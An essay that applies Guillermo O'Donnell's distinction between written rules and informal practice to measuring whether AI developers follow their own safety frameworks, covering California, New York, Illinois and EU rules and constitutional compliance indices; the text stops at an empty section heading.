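# O'Donnell's gap between formal rules and practice as a measure of whether AI developers follow their safety policies

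## O'Donnell's argument about rules and practice, and the safety policies AI developers publish

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies usually called safety frameworks. These describe how the companies will test their models for severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and what they will do if the tests find any. Anyone can read a framework, but it is much harder to find out whether engineers follow it when a launch date is close, or when they give a new model version to a few hundred more colleagues. Since January 2026, California has been able to seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework.

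Political scientists met a similar difficulty with constitutions. In 1996 the Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell argued that many new democracies operated by informal rules, which were unwritten but which people knew, followed and expected others to follow. He thought his colleagues overlooked these rules because they were looking at the formal, written ones. Researchers could turn his argument into a measurement by recording how far people depart from a written rule when it applies. O'Donnell was writing about states, and no published study seems to have applied his distinction to an AI developer, so applying it to one is an experiment, and parts of it fail.

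The gap between a developer's formal rules and its practice measures compliance, meaning whether people do what a rule requires when the rule applies. It does not measure adequacy, meaning whether the policy would reduce risk enough if everyone followed it, so a company that fully follows a weak policy would show no gap.

### Elections and favours

O'Donnell (1996) argued in *Another Institutionalization* that Latin America's new democracies had two very strong institutions, neither of which political scientists recognised as an institution. Most scholars in the early 1990s thought that these countries had weak institutions or none, and would count as "consolidated" once they had developed them. The *Journal of Democracy* published an abridged version of the paper in April 1996 as *Illusions About Consolidation*.

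O'Donnell defined an institution as a "regularized pattern of interaction that is known, practiced, and accepted" by people who expect to keep dealing with one another under its rules, even if they don't approve of it. An institution in this sense doesn't need a building, a charter or a written text. If every importer at a customs office knows the unofficial price of quick clearance, that practice is an institution, whatever the customs code requires.

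O'Donnell was writing about polyarchies, the political theorist Robert Dahl's term for states with elected officials, fair and inclusive elections, and enough freedom of speech, information and association to make the elections meaningful. Elections, one of the two institutions, are governed by detailed written rules, and voters and politicians take for granted that they will happen on schedule and that the winner will take office. But they are intermittent, and some have no permanent organisation behind them. The other institution, which O'Donnell called particularism, operates every day but isn't set out in any statute. The term broadly covers patronage, nepotism, favours and dealings that the written rules would class as corrupt.

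O'Donnell counted twelve polyarchies in Latin America, with reservations about Chile and Peru. In only three of them, Costa Rica, Chile and Uruguay, did the executive, congress, parties and courts work reasonably close to their written rules. He thought the older democracies had particularism too, but to a lesser degree. As a sign of the difference, he pointed to how leniently politicians, the public and even judges in the newer democracies treat what would be a grave conflict of interest in the older ones.

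O'Donnell observed that where behaviour fits the formal rules closely, those rules save researchers work, because they predict what people will do. Where the fit is loose, the researcher has a "double task": to describe what people actually do, and to find out the rules, usually informal, that they are following. He insisted that recording the misfit is "no substitute for studying the actual rules that are being followed", and that it gives no ground for assuming people will gradually move towards the written rules. People in these settings are as rational as anyone else, but an outsider can't follow their reasoning without knowing the rules they have in mind.

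The second half of the task matters because the size of a gap doesn't explain it. Suppose a software company's policy requires a signed risk review before any internal release, and an investigator finds that 40 of 100 releases had none. The 40 may all be small updates that the whole team understood to be exempt, or they may all be releases that one senior manager wanted quickly. The investigator could use either pattern, but not the written policy, to predict which release will skip review next. The two patterns also call for different remedies.

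O'Donnell also argued that practices that depart from the formal rules can be stable. The political scientist Adam Przeworski had described democracy as consolidated when acting within its institutions is the equilibrium of everyone's separate strategies, so that nobody gains by acting outside them. O'Donnell replied that this assumes only one equilibrium, in which behaviour fits the formal rules. A country where everyone trades favours, and expects everyone else to, may also be in equilibrium. Most people would consider that equilibrium worse, but it need not create any pressure to change.

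### The quarrel over tests of consolidation

O'Donnell argued against using the gap between formal rules and practice as a yardstick, with a wide gap meaning an immature democracy and a narrow gap a consolidated one. He attributed this yardstick to the scholars he was criticising, so it would be a misreading to attribute it to him.

O'Donnell objected partly that the literature was inconsistent, since particularism was rampant in Italy, Japan and India, yet it did not list these long-lived democracies as unconsolidated. He also could not tell whether its standard was an average of the old democracies, an ideal type, or a list of traits that scholars happened to like. The literature assumed that new democracies were on their way somewhere and that obstacles were holding them back, which he called teleological. In a later passage, preserved in Wikisum's *Illusions and conceptual flaws*, he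 compared this to seeing a seed as basically a potential tree. The observer describes the thing by what it has not yet become, and then groups quite different things together because they lack the same features. He applied the criticism to his own earlier writing, which had referred to "stunted" democracies and a "second transition" to a consolidated regime.

O'Donnell wrote that the extent to which behaviour follows formal rules is "difficult to gauge empirically", and he offered no procedure for gauging it. Other people developed the numerical indices of rule and practice that political scientists use.

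The dispute became heated over five indicators of a consolidated democracy, which O'Donnell drew from a 1995 volume on Southern Europe edited by Richard Gunther, Nikiforos Diamandouros and Hans-Jürgen Puhle. The indicators were that former rivals alternate in power, support for the regime survives extreme economic hardship, the state defeats and punishes a handful of rebels, the regime stays stable while the party system is in upheaval, and no significant party or movement opposes the system as such. O'Donnell applied them to Latin America. Governments there had alternated peacefully as often as in Southern Europe. In Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil, support for the regime had survived far deeper recessions and quadruple-digit inflation. The record on punishing rebels was poor in both regions. Bolivia, Brazil and Ecuador had seen party upheavals as radical as any, and neither region had significant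 antisystem parties. He remarked that by these indicators one could call the Latin American countries the more consolidated ones, and he took this to show that the indicators were hopelessly ambiguous.

The three editors, Gunther, Diamandouros and Puhle, replied in October 1996 with *O'Donnell's "Illusions"*. According to one reader's notes on the reply (*O'Donnell's 'Illusions'*, 2011), they said that four of the five indicators were not theirs and rejected them outright, but stood by the absence of an antisystem party. They also denied that their concept was teleological, and argued that particularism and clientelism, though present in every democracy, cause discontent over unequal treatment and can eventually deprive a democracy of its legitimacy.

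The editors have a point about the indicators. O'Donnell noted in a footnote that, on the same page he was quoting, they refused to make alternation in power a prerequisite of consolidation. He had quoted them as offering things that "may constitute evidence" of consolidation, and something can be evidence for a condition without being required for it. This distinction weakens his criticism of the list, and it also means that citing the five indicators as the editors' agreed test would be a mistake.

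Most of his case stands without the list. O'Donnell's *Illusions and Conceptual Flaws* (1996), his answer to the editors, quotes their definition of consolidation, which rests on "substantial attitudinal support and behavioral compliance" with the new institutions and their rules. That definition still depends on how well behaviour fits the rules. He also pointed out that the editors' argument was circular, because they used the ability to stay stable through a crisis to distinguish consolidated regimes from unconsolidated ones, and also treated stability as a result of consolidation. A study designed that way cannot show whether consolidation produces stability. Similarly, a study of a company that counts "no serious incidents" as a sign that staff follow the safety policy can never show that following the policy prevents incidents. The term itself was causing trouble by then, and Schedler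 (2025), the Chinese translation of a 1998 article, proposes using "consolidation" only to mean preventing a democracy's breakdown or erosion.

The remaining disagreement is over whether a wide gap between formal rules and practice can last. O'Donnell thought it could, while the editors thought it would gradually weaken the system. Neither argument settles the question for a company, which would take repeated measurements over some years to answer. The editors' reply also contains a sound rule of evidence. According to *O’Donnell’s ‘Illusions’*, accusations by rival parties were not enough to classify a party as antisystem. The analyst had to confirm it independently from the party's own programme, its leaders' speeches or probing interviews. AI companies are rivals too, so one company's allegations about another's safety practices should also be confirmed independently.

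The gap between formal rules and practice can describe how an organisation works, which is how O'Donnell used it when he sorted democracies into formally and informally institutionalised ones. It should not be used as a maturity score, because a low score would not mean that an AI developer is at an early stage and will come to follow its policy as it matures.

### Horizontal accountability

O'Donnell thought that the gap between formal rules and practice went together with a lack of horizontal accountability. Voters in the new democracies could throw a government out, and often did, but these countries largely lacked bodies with the authority to check and sanction other bodies, as a court or an audit agency may do with a ministry. Formally institutionalised democracies have a network of such bodies. O'Donnell thought this network gives officials reasons to behave, including the threat of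 severe sanctions and public disgrace, and he did not suppose that they are better people than officials elsewhere.

O'Donnell described how the network decays. A president who sees an election win as a licence to govern as he thinks fit treats congress, the courts and the control agencies as hindrances, and weakens them. Without real power, these institutions perform badly, a point O'Donnell took from Max Weber, and their poor performance seems to confirm the president's view of them.

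O'Donnell gave several reasons why elections in the same countries still stay fairly clean. Foreign governments and the foreign press pay close attention, and their endorsement of a vote as fair is valuable. Opposition parties are present at the polling stations and share an interest in preventing fraud. Citizens also care more than usual. The formal rules therefore hold when outsiders are watching, competitors are enforcing them, and everyone knows the date in advance. Applied to an AI company, this gives the testable prediction that staff should follow the framework most closely at a public launch and less closely in the long stretches between launches.

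### What a safety framework contains

Frameworks differ considerably in length and strictness, but the main ones have a similar structure. The company lists the kinds of severe harm it is worried about and sets a threshold for each, a level of capability at which a model could contribute seriously to that harm. It commits to testing models against the thresholds and to having certain safeguards in place once a model crosses one. It also names the people who decide whether the tests and safeguards are good enough.

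The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a fairly typical example. It tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and for a Critical model it commits to having them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

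Applying a word like "sufficiently" takes a lot of judgement, but the document commits the company to acts that someone either performs or does not: running the tests, sending the results to the group, and holding the release until the leadership has decided.

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have since published theirs. In 2025, California's legislature found that the major developers already had frameworks, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public (AGORA's archive copy of the enacted law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In 2026, frameworks became mandatory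 for the largest American companies.

### When a framework binds

Until 2026, no American statute required an AI developer to have a safety framework or to follow it. Companies made these commitments voluntarily, and a company that broke them faced mostly embarrassment. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, changed this. The state enacted it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

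Its main duties fall on what it calls a large frontier developer. Such a company has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. It must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The text in AGORA lists ten subjects that the framework has to address. These include the thresholds and how the company assesses them, the safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, the response to incidents, and the internal governance meant to ensure that the company carries all this out. Two of the ten cover the company's own use of its models. The framework must describe how staff review risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it extensively internally, and how the company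 handles catastrophic risk from its internal use.

The legislature set the subjects a framework must cover but left the content to the company, without fixing any thresholds or naming any safeguards. Among other things, the state can punish a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The civil penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That cap is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company comes under these duties. An earlier version of the bill had a cap of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The act also leaves "violation" undefined. If a team skips one required test and then ships five model versions, it is unclear whether that makes one violation or five. A researcher who wants to calculate a rate of compliance has to answer the same question.

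The act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk counts only if the harm would come from the model assisting with weapons, carrying out a crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or escaping control. The statutory duty therefore doesn't cover a company's promises about lesser harms, even if they appear in the same document. The act also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Each company must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

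California's terms do not seem to have changed since. The comparison of state laws in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), dated 15 July, gives them as enacted. Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, writing that November in *Trust but Verify* (2026), say the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims, though how well those bodies can verify routine decisions is a separate question.

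New York rewrote its law to match California's. The legislature passed a first version in 2025, then repealed and replaced the text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The duty in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording as California's, except that the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In November the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

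Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor once a year. According to Latham & Watkins, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of those published with redactions. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describe each material deviation with an explanation and a rationale, and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase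 of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The audit also comes closer than anything else in these three laws to the first half of O'Donnell's double task, describing what people did. It does not cover the second half, because an auditor can list deviations without asking what rule the staff were following instead.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show that they are meeting this obligation by following the voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter commits to write a framework, put it into practice, keep it up to date and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy.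 At least once a year, it must assess both whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has adhered to it, including any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. Fines apply to breaches of the AI Act, not the Code, and can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission has been able to impose them since 2 August 2026.

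| Jurisdiction | Duty to follow one's own framework | Maximum penalty | Yearly check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | None required |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None required |
| Illinois | From 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Independent audit |
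| European Union | Through the voluntary Code | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | Company's own assessment |

Under all four arrangements, the company writes the rules it must obey. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends mandated transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is reasonable, but once a state can fine a company for breaking its own promises, the company's lawyers have a reason to want fewer and vaguer ones. A framework that commits staff to "appropriate" testing at "suitable" intervals is very hard to break. Compliance could then rise even as the policies became less adequate, and a study that measured only compliance would show an improvement.

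### From a state to a company

O'Donnell's definition of an institution easily applies to a company, because it covers people who deal with one another repeatedly and know what to expect, as the members of an engineering team do. He mentions that many countries have jokes about the naive foreigner who gets into trouble by following the formal rules, and people at most workplaces could tell a similar joke about a new hire.

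O'Donnell's contrast between the intermittent and the permanent also applies to AI developers. A public launch resembles an election in that the date is known, the press and competitors are watching, and the developer publishes documents. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but the act defines "deploy" as making the model available to third parties, so using a model inside the company that built it triggers no public report. The developer's safety framework still applies to this internal use. The developer sends the state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months, and the state keeps it confidential. For most of the year, then, the formal rules are in force but hardly anyone outside the company is watching, and O'Donnell found that particularism thrives under those conditions.

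Particularism applies less well to AI developers. For O'Donnell it was a breach of the line between public duty and private interest, and a private company has no such line, because its staff are supposed to serve the company. An informal rule that displaces a safety rule there is unlikely to involve favours to friends. It is more likely to be something like "keep to the launch date unless the evidence of danger is overwhelming", and the people who follow it may believe that they are doing their jobs well. O'Donnell's method of looking for the rule in use still applies, but the content of that rule has to be worked out afresh.

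The comparison is weakest on who makes the rules. Presidents in the countries O'Donnell studied ignored constitutions or worked around them, partly because they could not easily rewrite them, but a company's leadership can rewrite its safety framework overnight. SB 53 requires the company to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but no outside body has to approve it. Some frameworks already allow for exceptions, such as OpenAI's 2025 version, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A developer can therefore close a gap between rules and practice by weakening the rules. Anyone measuring compliance needs to know which version was in force when each decision was made, and should report changes to the text alongside the compliance rate. Otherwise, a company that loosens its policy will look better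 than one that keeps a strict policy and sometimes breaks it.

A company can also dismiss people who object, which a state cannot do to its citizens. SB 53 gives some protection by barring developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior. Breaking the framework counts as a violation. But "covered employee" includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who sees a skipped review has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and the legislature removed contractors from the new protections before passing the bill. O'Donnell's institutions rest on acceptance without approval, but when employees stay silent, it can be very hard to tell whether they accept a practice or fear for their jobs.

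Horizontal accountability inside a company is correspondingly weak. A safety team may have the written power to delay a release, but its members usually ultimately report to the same chief executive as the people who want to go ahead. A board committee is somewhat more independent. A state attorney general, the European Commission and the Illinois auditor are outside the company and fit O'Donnell's description best, though the auditor cannot impose sanctions.

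O'Donnell wrote about habits with deep historical roots, whereas the leading AI companies are young, hire fast and reorganise often, and their frameworks date from 2023 at the earliest. Staff who depart from such a policy may be following an informal rule that everyone knows, but they may equally be improvising, with each team doing so differently and no shared expectation among them. This limits the second half of the double task, because an investigator who has found a gap between policy and practice may find no informal rule behind the practice.

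## How political scientists measure the distance between written rules and practice

O'Donnell thought it hard to gauge how closely behaviour follows formal rules, but researchers have since tried to measure this for most of the world's countries. They list what a constitution promises, rate what the government does, and calculate how well the two agree. These measures cover the first half of his double task, describing what people do, but they don't identify the informal rules that officials follow when they depart from the constitution. The same arithmetic works for a company's safety policy, but the choice of how to score silence can determine which of two companies looks better.

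### Scoring a constitution

The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg produced the first dataset of this kind in *Sham Constitutions* (2013). Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2023), in *The comparative constitutional compliance database*, describe how it works. Law and Versteeg read 729 constitutions from 188 countries and noted which of 15 rights each one promised, from the prohibition of torture to the right to education. They also gave each country a practice score for each right, between zero for no relevant protection and one for full protection. Their formula uses only the rights that the constitution promises:

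score = (sum of the practice scores on the promised rights) ÷ (number of promised rights)

If a constitution promises four rights, and the government's practice scores on them are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the country scores 2.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.63. Rights that the constitution leaves out affect neither the sum nor the divisor. Law and Versteeg used a separate index, which they called overperformance, for rights that a government protects without having promised them.

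The practice scores took the most work. Most came from a dataset by the political scientists David Cingranelli and David Richards, which Versteeg (2010) had already used in her doctoral thesis, *Words of Liberty*. The dataset's coders read the yearly human rights reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International and rate each government's respect for a right from 0 (none) to 2 (full). The index therefore depends on outside organisations that had been reporting on governments for decades. Anyone measuring an AI developer would have to find or create an equivalent source of reports.

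Cingranelli and Richards did not cover every right, so Law and Versteeg drew on four more sources, including World Bank figures on literacy and life expectancy. They then had to decide for themselves what literacy rate counts as keeping a promise of education. Gutmann and colleagues call such figures a rather crude proxy. In her thesis, Versteeg had used public spending instead, arguing that literacy and life expectancy also depend on circumstances a government can't control. Her reasoning applies to safety policies too. Whether staff ran a promised test is a more direct measure of compliance than whether the model later caused harm, because harm also depends on many other things.

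The thesis also shows why the gap is worth measuring. Versteeg compared constitutional promises with practice year by year. For rights such as freedom from torture, the correlation stayed between about −0.1 and 0.1, so knowing what a constitution promised would hardly have helped anyone predict how the police behaved. She warned that a simple correlation can't show that constitutions have no effect, because it leaves out other differences between countries.

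Gutmann and colleagues built a larger index, the Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database, which covers 14 constitutional rules in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. The rules range from judicial independence and free media to freedom from slavery. All the information on constitutional texts comes from one project, in which two people code each text independently and a third resolves their disagreements. All the information on practice comes from another, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), which relies on more than 3,500 country experts. For each rule in each year, a country gets one of three values:

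| | Government follows the rule | Government does not follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution contains the rule | 1 | 0 |
| Constitution does not contain the rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A country thus starts at 0.5 on every rule and can move up or down only by making a commitment.

Deciding whether a government follows a rule requires a cut-off. The V-Dem ratings mostly have five levels, and Gutmann and colleagues score the top two as 1, for compliance, and the rest as 0. A government meets the cut-off for freedom of assembly if it generally allows peaceful gatherings and arbitrarily forbids them only in rare cases. A government can therefore score 1 despite some violations, and a small change in an expert's rating can move a country from 1 to 0 if it crosses the cut-off. Where several ratings apply to the same rule, the government has to meet the cut-off on all of them.

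To calculate the published totals, Gutmann and colleagues group the rules into four areas, use factor analysis to give more weight to the rules most representative of their area, average the four results, and rescale the averages so that the mean across all countries and years is zero. Costa Rica's score of 1.86 for the 1990s is almost two standard deviations above that mean, but it does not show what share of its promises the government kept.

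### Asking experts for a single grade

V-Dem also offers a much simpler measure. It asks experts how far members of the executive respect the constitution, on a five-point scale from violating it at will to never violating it, and uses a statistical model to combine their answers. The measure covers the whole constitution, including parts for which nobody has separate data on practice. It is available for about 19,000 country-years, compared with 11,000 in the database.

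Gutmann and colleagues object that nobody knows which parts of the constitution an expert had in mind when giving a rating, or whether two experts on different countries mean the same thing by respecting it. One may rely on her own reading of the text while another counts only the violations that a court has found. Experts also rated respect for the constitution in Algeria before 1962 and Angola before 1975, when neither country was independent or had a national constitution. Their ratings for recent years put China above the United States, which Gutmann and colleagues find hard to justify.

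The database also relies on expert judgement, since its practice scores come from V-Dem, so the objection to the single grade is only that its question is too broad. Two experts are more likely to agree on what it means for the police to allow a demonstration than on what it means to respect a constitution. A disagreement between the two measures doesn't prove the single grade wrong, because the experts may have been thinking of provisions outside the 14 rules. The correlation between the database's overall index and the single grade is 0.67, so each accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other. If a panel of specialists gave each AI developer one grade for keeping to its safety policy, readers would also struggle to know what the grade meant.

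The separate scores let researchers test explanations for compliance. Gutmann and colleagues found that compliance was about half a standard deviation higher under constitutions that allow a head of state or government to be dismissed for violating constitutional rules. They found no clear difference where officials must swear an oath to the constitution, a requirement about three times as common in their data as the dismissal rules. They want a stronger test before treating the link with dismissal rules as causal, but the finding is consistent with O'Donnell's view that officials behave better when another body can sanction them.

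### Two developers and the value of silence

Suppose a researcher lists ten safety rules that an AI developer might adopt, such as testing every model before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons. Developer A promises to follow all ten and follows seven, while Developer B promises to follow two and follows both.

| | Promises made | Promises kept | Law and Versteeg's formula | Database's coding, plain average |
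|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Developer B | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Law and Versteeg's formula divides the two promises B kept by the two it made, which gives B a perfect score. The database's coding gives B one point for each kept promise and half a point for each of the eight rules it never adopted, for a total of six out of ten. A scores the same under both methods because it adopted every rule. The companies' conduct is the same under both methods too, and the ranking reverses only because the formula leaves out the eight rules B never adopted, while the database's coding includes them and so pulls B's average down towards 0.5.

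The two methods give a company different incentives to make promises. Under Law and Versteeg's formula, a new promise raises the expected score only if the company's chance of keeping it is higher than the share of promises it has kept so far. A would need to be more than 70% sure. B has a perfect record, so another promise can't raise its score and may lower it. A company that cares about its score therefore does best to promise a few things it is certain to do. Under the database's coding, a promise is worth making whenever the company is more likely than not to keep it. This discourages ambitious promises less, but a company that expects to break a promise does better not to make it.

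The score of 0.5 for silence is a convention, and B would overtake A if silence scored more than 0.625. The results also depend on the length of the list. If the researcher added ten more rules that neither company had adopted, A would fall to 0.60 and B to 0.55, and the two would look almost alike. A researcher using this coding should therefore fix the list before looking at any company's policy, and be able to justify the rules on it.

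Neither method measures what B does about the eight rules it never adopted, so its scores would be the same whether it routinely followed all eight or none. This is reasonable in a measure of compliance, because a company can't break a promise it never made, but it makes either score a poor guide to which company is safer.

For states, the choice of method has mattered less than the example suggests. When Gutmann and colleagues recalculated their index using Law and Versteeg's treatment of silence, the two versions correlated at 0.92. Constitutions contain nine of the 14 rules on average, and the two versions get closer as the number of rules rises but diverge when a constitution contains very few. So a researcher comparing safety policies that differ greatly in how much they promise could not count on the two methods agreeing.

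Law described the project slightly differently when he announced an early version of the article in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012). He wrote that the lowest scores went to countries that promised many rights and failed to uphold them, while countries that promised little "don't do too badly, regardless of how they actually behave". His description fits a count of broken promises better than it fits the formula as Gutmann and colleagues report it, under which a country that makes one promise and breaks it scores zero. The difference is easy to overlook, so anyone who borrows the index should check which calculation it uses.

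A good index may not need to give credit for making more promises. The evidence from constitutions is mixed on whether having many does harm. Gutmann and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of their 14 rules a constitution contains and how well the government complies, and concluded that a large number of promises does no harm in itself. *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2025) used a list of 102 rights and followed countries through 96 adoptions of a new constitution. Where the new text was in the top quarter for number of rights, the country's human rights score was later about a third of a standard deviation lower than elsewhere.

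The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because Chilton and Versteeg measured how well governments protected rights overall, whether or not the constitution promised them. They also say they cannot definitively establish that the extra rights caused the decline. They argue that a government with too many promises to keep has to choose among them, and can use one as an excuse for breaking another. In Russia, they say, Vladimir Putin's government invoked the constitution's protection of religion and the family to restrict free speech. A company could do something similar if its policy promised both to fix security flaws immediately and to review every new model version in full, since staff who skipped the review could cite the promise of immediate fixes. It therefore seems safer to publish the number of promises and the share kept separately than to combine them into a score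 that rises with the length of the policy.

### Rules that make a difference

These indices compare conduct with written rules. In *Understanding Institutional Weakness*, Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019) instead ask how much would change if a rule disappeared. Writing about Latin America, where many written rules have little effect, they call a formal institution strong to the extent that it changes outcomes.

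Their definition uses three quantities. The outcome with the institution in place is *io*. The "preinstitutional outcome", *po*, is what would happen without it. Despite the name, this need not be what happened before the rule existed, because it is a counterfactual, the researcher's best estimate of what people would do if the rule were gone. Strength, *S*, is the distance between the two:

*S* = *io* − *po*

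The third quantity, *io′*, is the outcome the rule is designed to produce, and its distance from *po* is the institution's ambition. Brinks and colleagues identify that outcome from what the rule's text requires, setting aside its drafters' motives and wider policy aims. To judge the strength of a mining regulation, they would check whether companies follow the required practices and treat the effect on the environment as a separate matter. The same distinction separates compliance with a safety policy from the policy's adequacy.

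They consider measuring strength as the share of an institution's ambition that it achieves, *S* ÷ (*io′* − *po*). They allow this for comparing identical institutions but reject it as a general measure because it favours "institutions with meager levels of ambition".

Suppose developers A and B would each have carried out one of the ten safety measures without any policy, and B does nothing beyond its two promises. A's policy then raises the number of measures from one to seven, so its strength is 6. B's policy raises it from one to two, so its strength is 1. As a proportion of ambition, A achieves 6 out of 9, or 0.67, and B achieves 1 out of 1. The proportional measure therefore puts B ahead, as Law and Versteeg's formula did. The two calculations are the same when *po* is zero, meaning that neither company would have done anything without a policy.

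Strength in this sense is closer to what most people want to know about a safety policy, but it is much harder to measure than promises and acts, which leave records, because *po* describes something that never happened. Brinks and colleagues suggest looking at history. If many presidents served several terms before a country introduced a one-term limit and none has since, the limit is probably having an effect. A researcher could similarly look at what an AI developer's staff did before the policy existed, but models and teams change so quickly that the comparison may not hold for long. The researcher would still need separate tests of whether a rule changes decisions.

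### Three kinds of weakness

Brinks and colleagues divide institutional weakness into noncompliance, insignificance and instability. A compliance index detects only noncompliance.

Noncompliance occurs when people disregard a rule that requires them to change their behaviour. Sometimes officials choose not to enforce the rule, as Brazilian governments did with many environmental regulations until the early 1990s. Sometimes they try and fail, as the United States did with Prohibition. In other cases the penalty is too small to deter people. A French law of 2000 required parties to field equal numbers of men and women as candidates, and the larger parties paid the fines instead. A researcher who checked only whether the authorities had imposed the penalties would have missed the violation, which a count of the candidates would have revealed. A researcher could make the same mistake with California's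 law, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation, by taking the payment of fines as evidence that a developer's safety rules were working.

A rule is insignificant if everyone follows it and nobody would behave differently without it. For example, Peru banned the re-election of mayors, governors and members of congress when hardly any of them were being re-elected. An earlier Peruvian reform created a seven-judge constitutional court but required six votes to strike down a law. The government's majority in the legislature had chosen all seven judges, and any two of them could keep a law in force, so the government could obey every ruling without giving anything up.

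Laws that require consultation with indigenous communities before mining or drilling can also be followed without changing the outcome. Brinks and colleagues cite a count of 66 such consultations in Bolivia, Mexico and Peru, all of which ended in approval. An index of compliance would count all 66 as successes. It would also give a perfect score to a developer whose policy required a test that its engineers already ran on every model for their own purposes.

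Brinks and colleagues suggest that the effort put into enforcement is one clue for recognising such cases. A state that works hard to make people obey a rule presumably believes that they would otherwise act differently. If a company assigns several people to chase teams to complete a particular review, the review is probably a burden on those teams. A lack of enforcement effort is harder to interpret, because staff may follow a demanding rule willingly.

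Instability means that the rules change so often, and in such contradictory directions, that nobody can form settled expectations about them. Venezuela went through thirteen electoral laws between 1958 and 1998. Repeated reversals are the clearest warning sign, as in Ecuador, which adopted a two-term limit on presidents in 2008, voted under President Rafael Correa to abolish it from 2021, and restored it under his successor. Some changes keep a rule as strong as it was, such as raising the minimum wage in line with inflation, and Brinks and colleagues admit that how much change is excessive depends on the context.

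An index of compliance misses instability because it compares each year's conduct with that year's text. If developer A deletes the three promises it has been breaking and changes nothing else, its score rises from 0.70 to 1.00 under Law and Versteeg's formula. Under the database's coding, it rises to 0.85 because three scores of 0 become 0.5. The strength of the policy remains 6, since staff still carry out seven safety measures and would have carried out only one without it.

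The opposite error is also possible, because a rule can weaken while its text stays the same. A minimum wage that stays fixed through ten years of inflation protects workers less each year, even if every employer pays it. A safety policy can weaken in the same way if it requires a test designed for 2023 models. Staff could comply fully by running that test on every new model, long after it had stopped distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones.

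## Turning a safety policy into rules that can be tested

An index of compliance starts from a list of rules. Researchers who score constitutions could look for the same 14 or 15 promises in every text. Safety frameworks vary more, and much of their text explains the company's thinking or describes what it hopes to do. Before researchers can count how often staff follow a framework, they have to break it into separate rules, each clear enough for two readers to agree on whether staff followed it. How they choose and word these rules can affect the final score as much as the staff's conduct does.

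A researcher first chooses the document and identifies the version in force on the day of each decision. The researcher then extracts the commitments, splits each one into five parts, sets aside statements of intention, and decides how to score the rest. Published research supports several of these steps, but the sequence and the five-part breakdown are a proposal that nobody seems to have tried on an AI developer.

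### Choosing the document and the version

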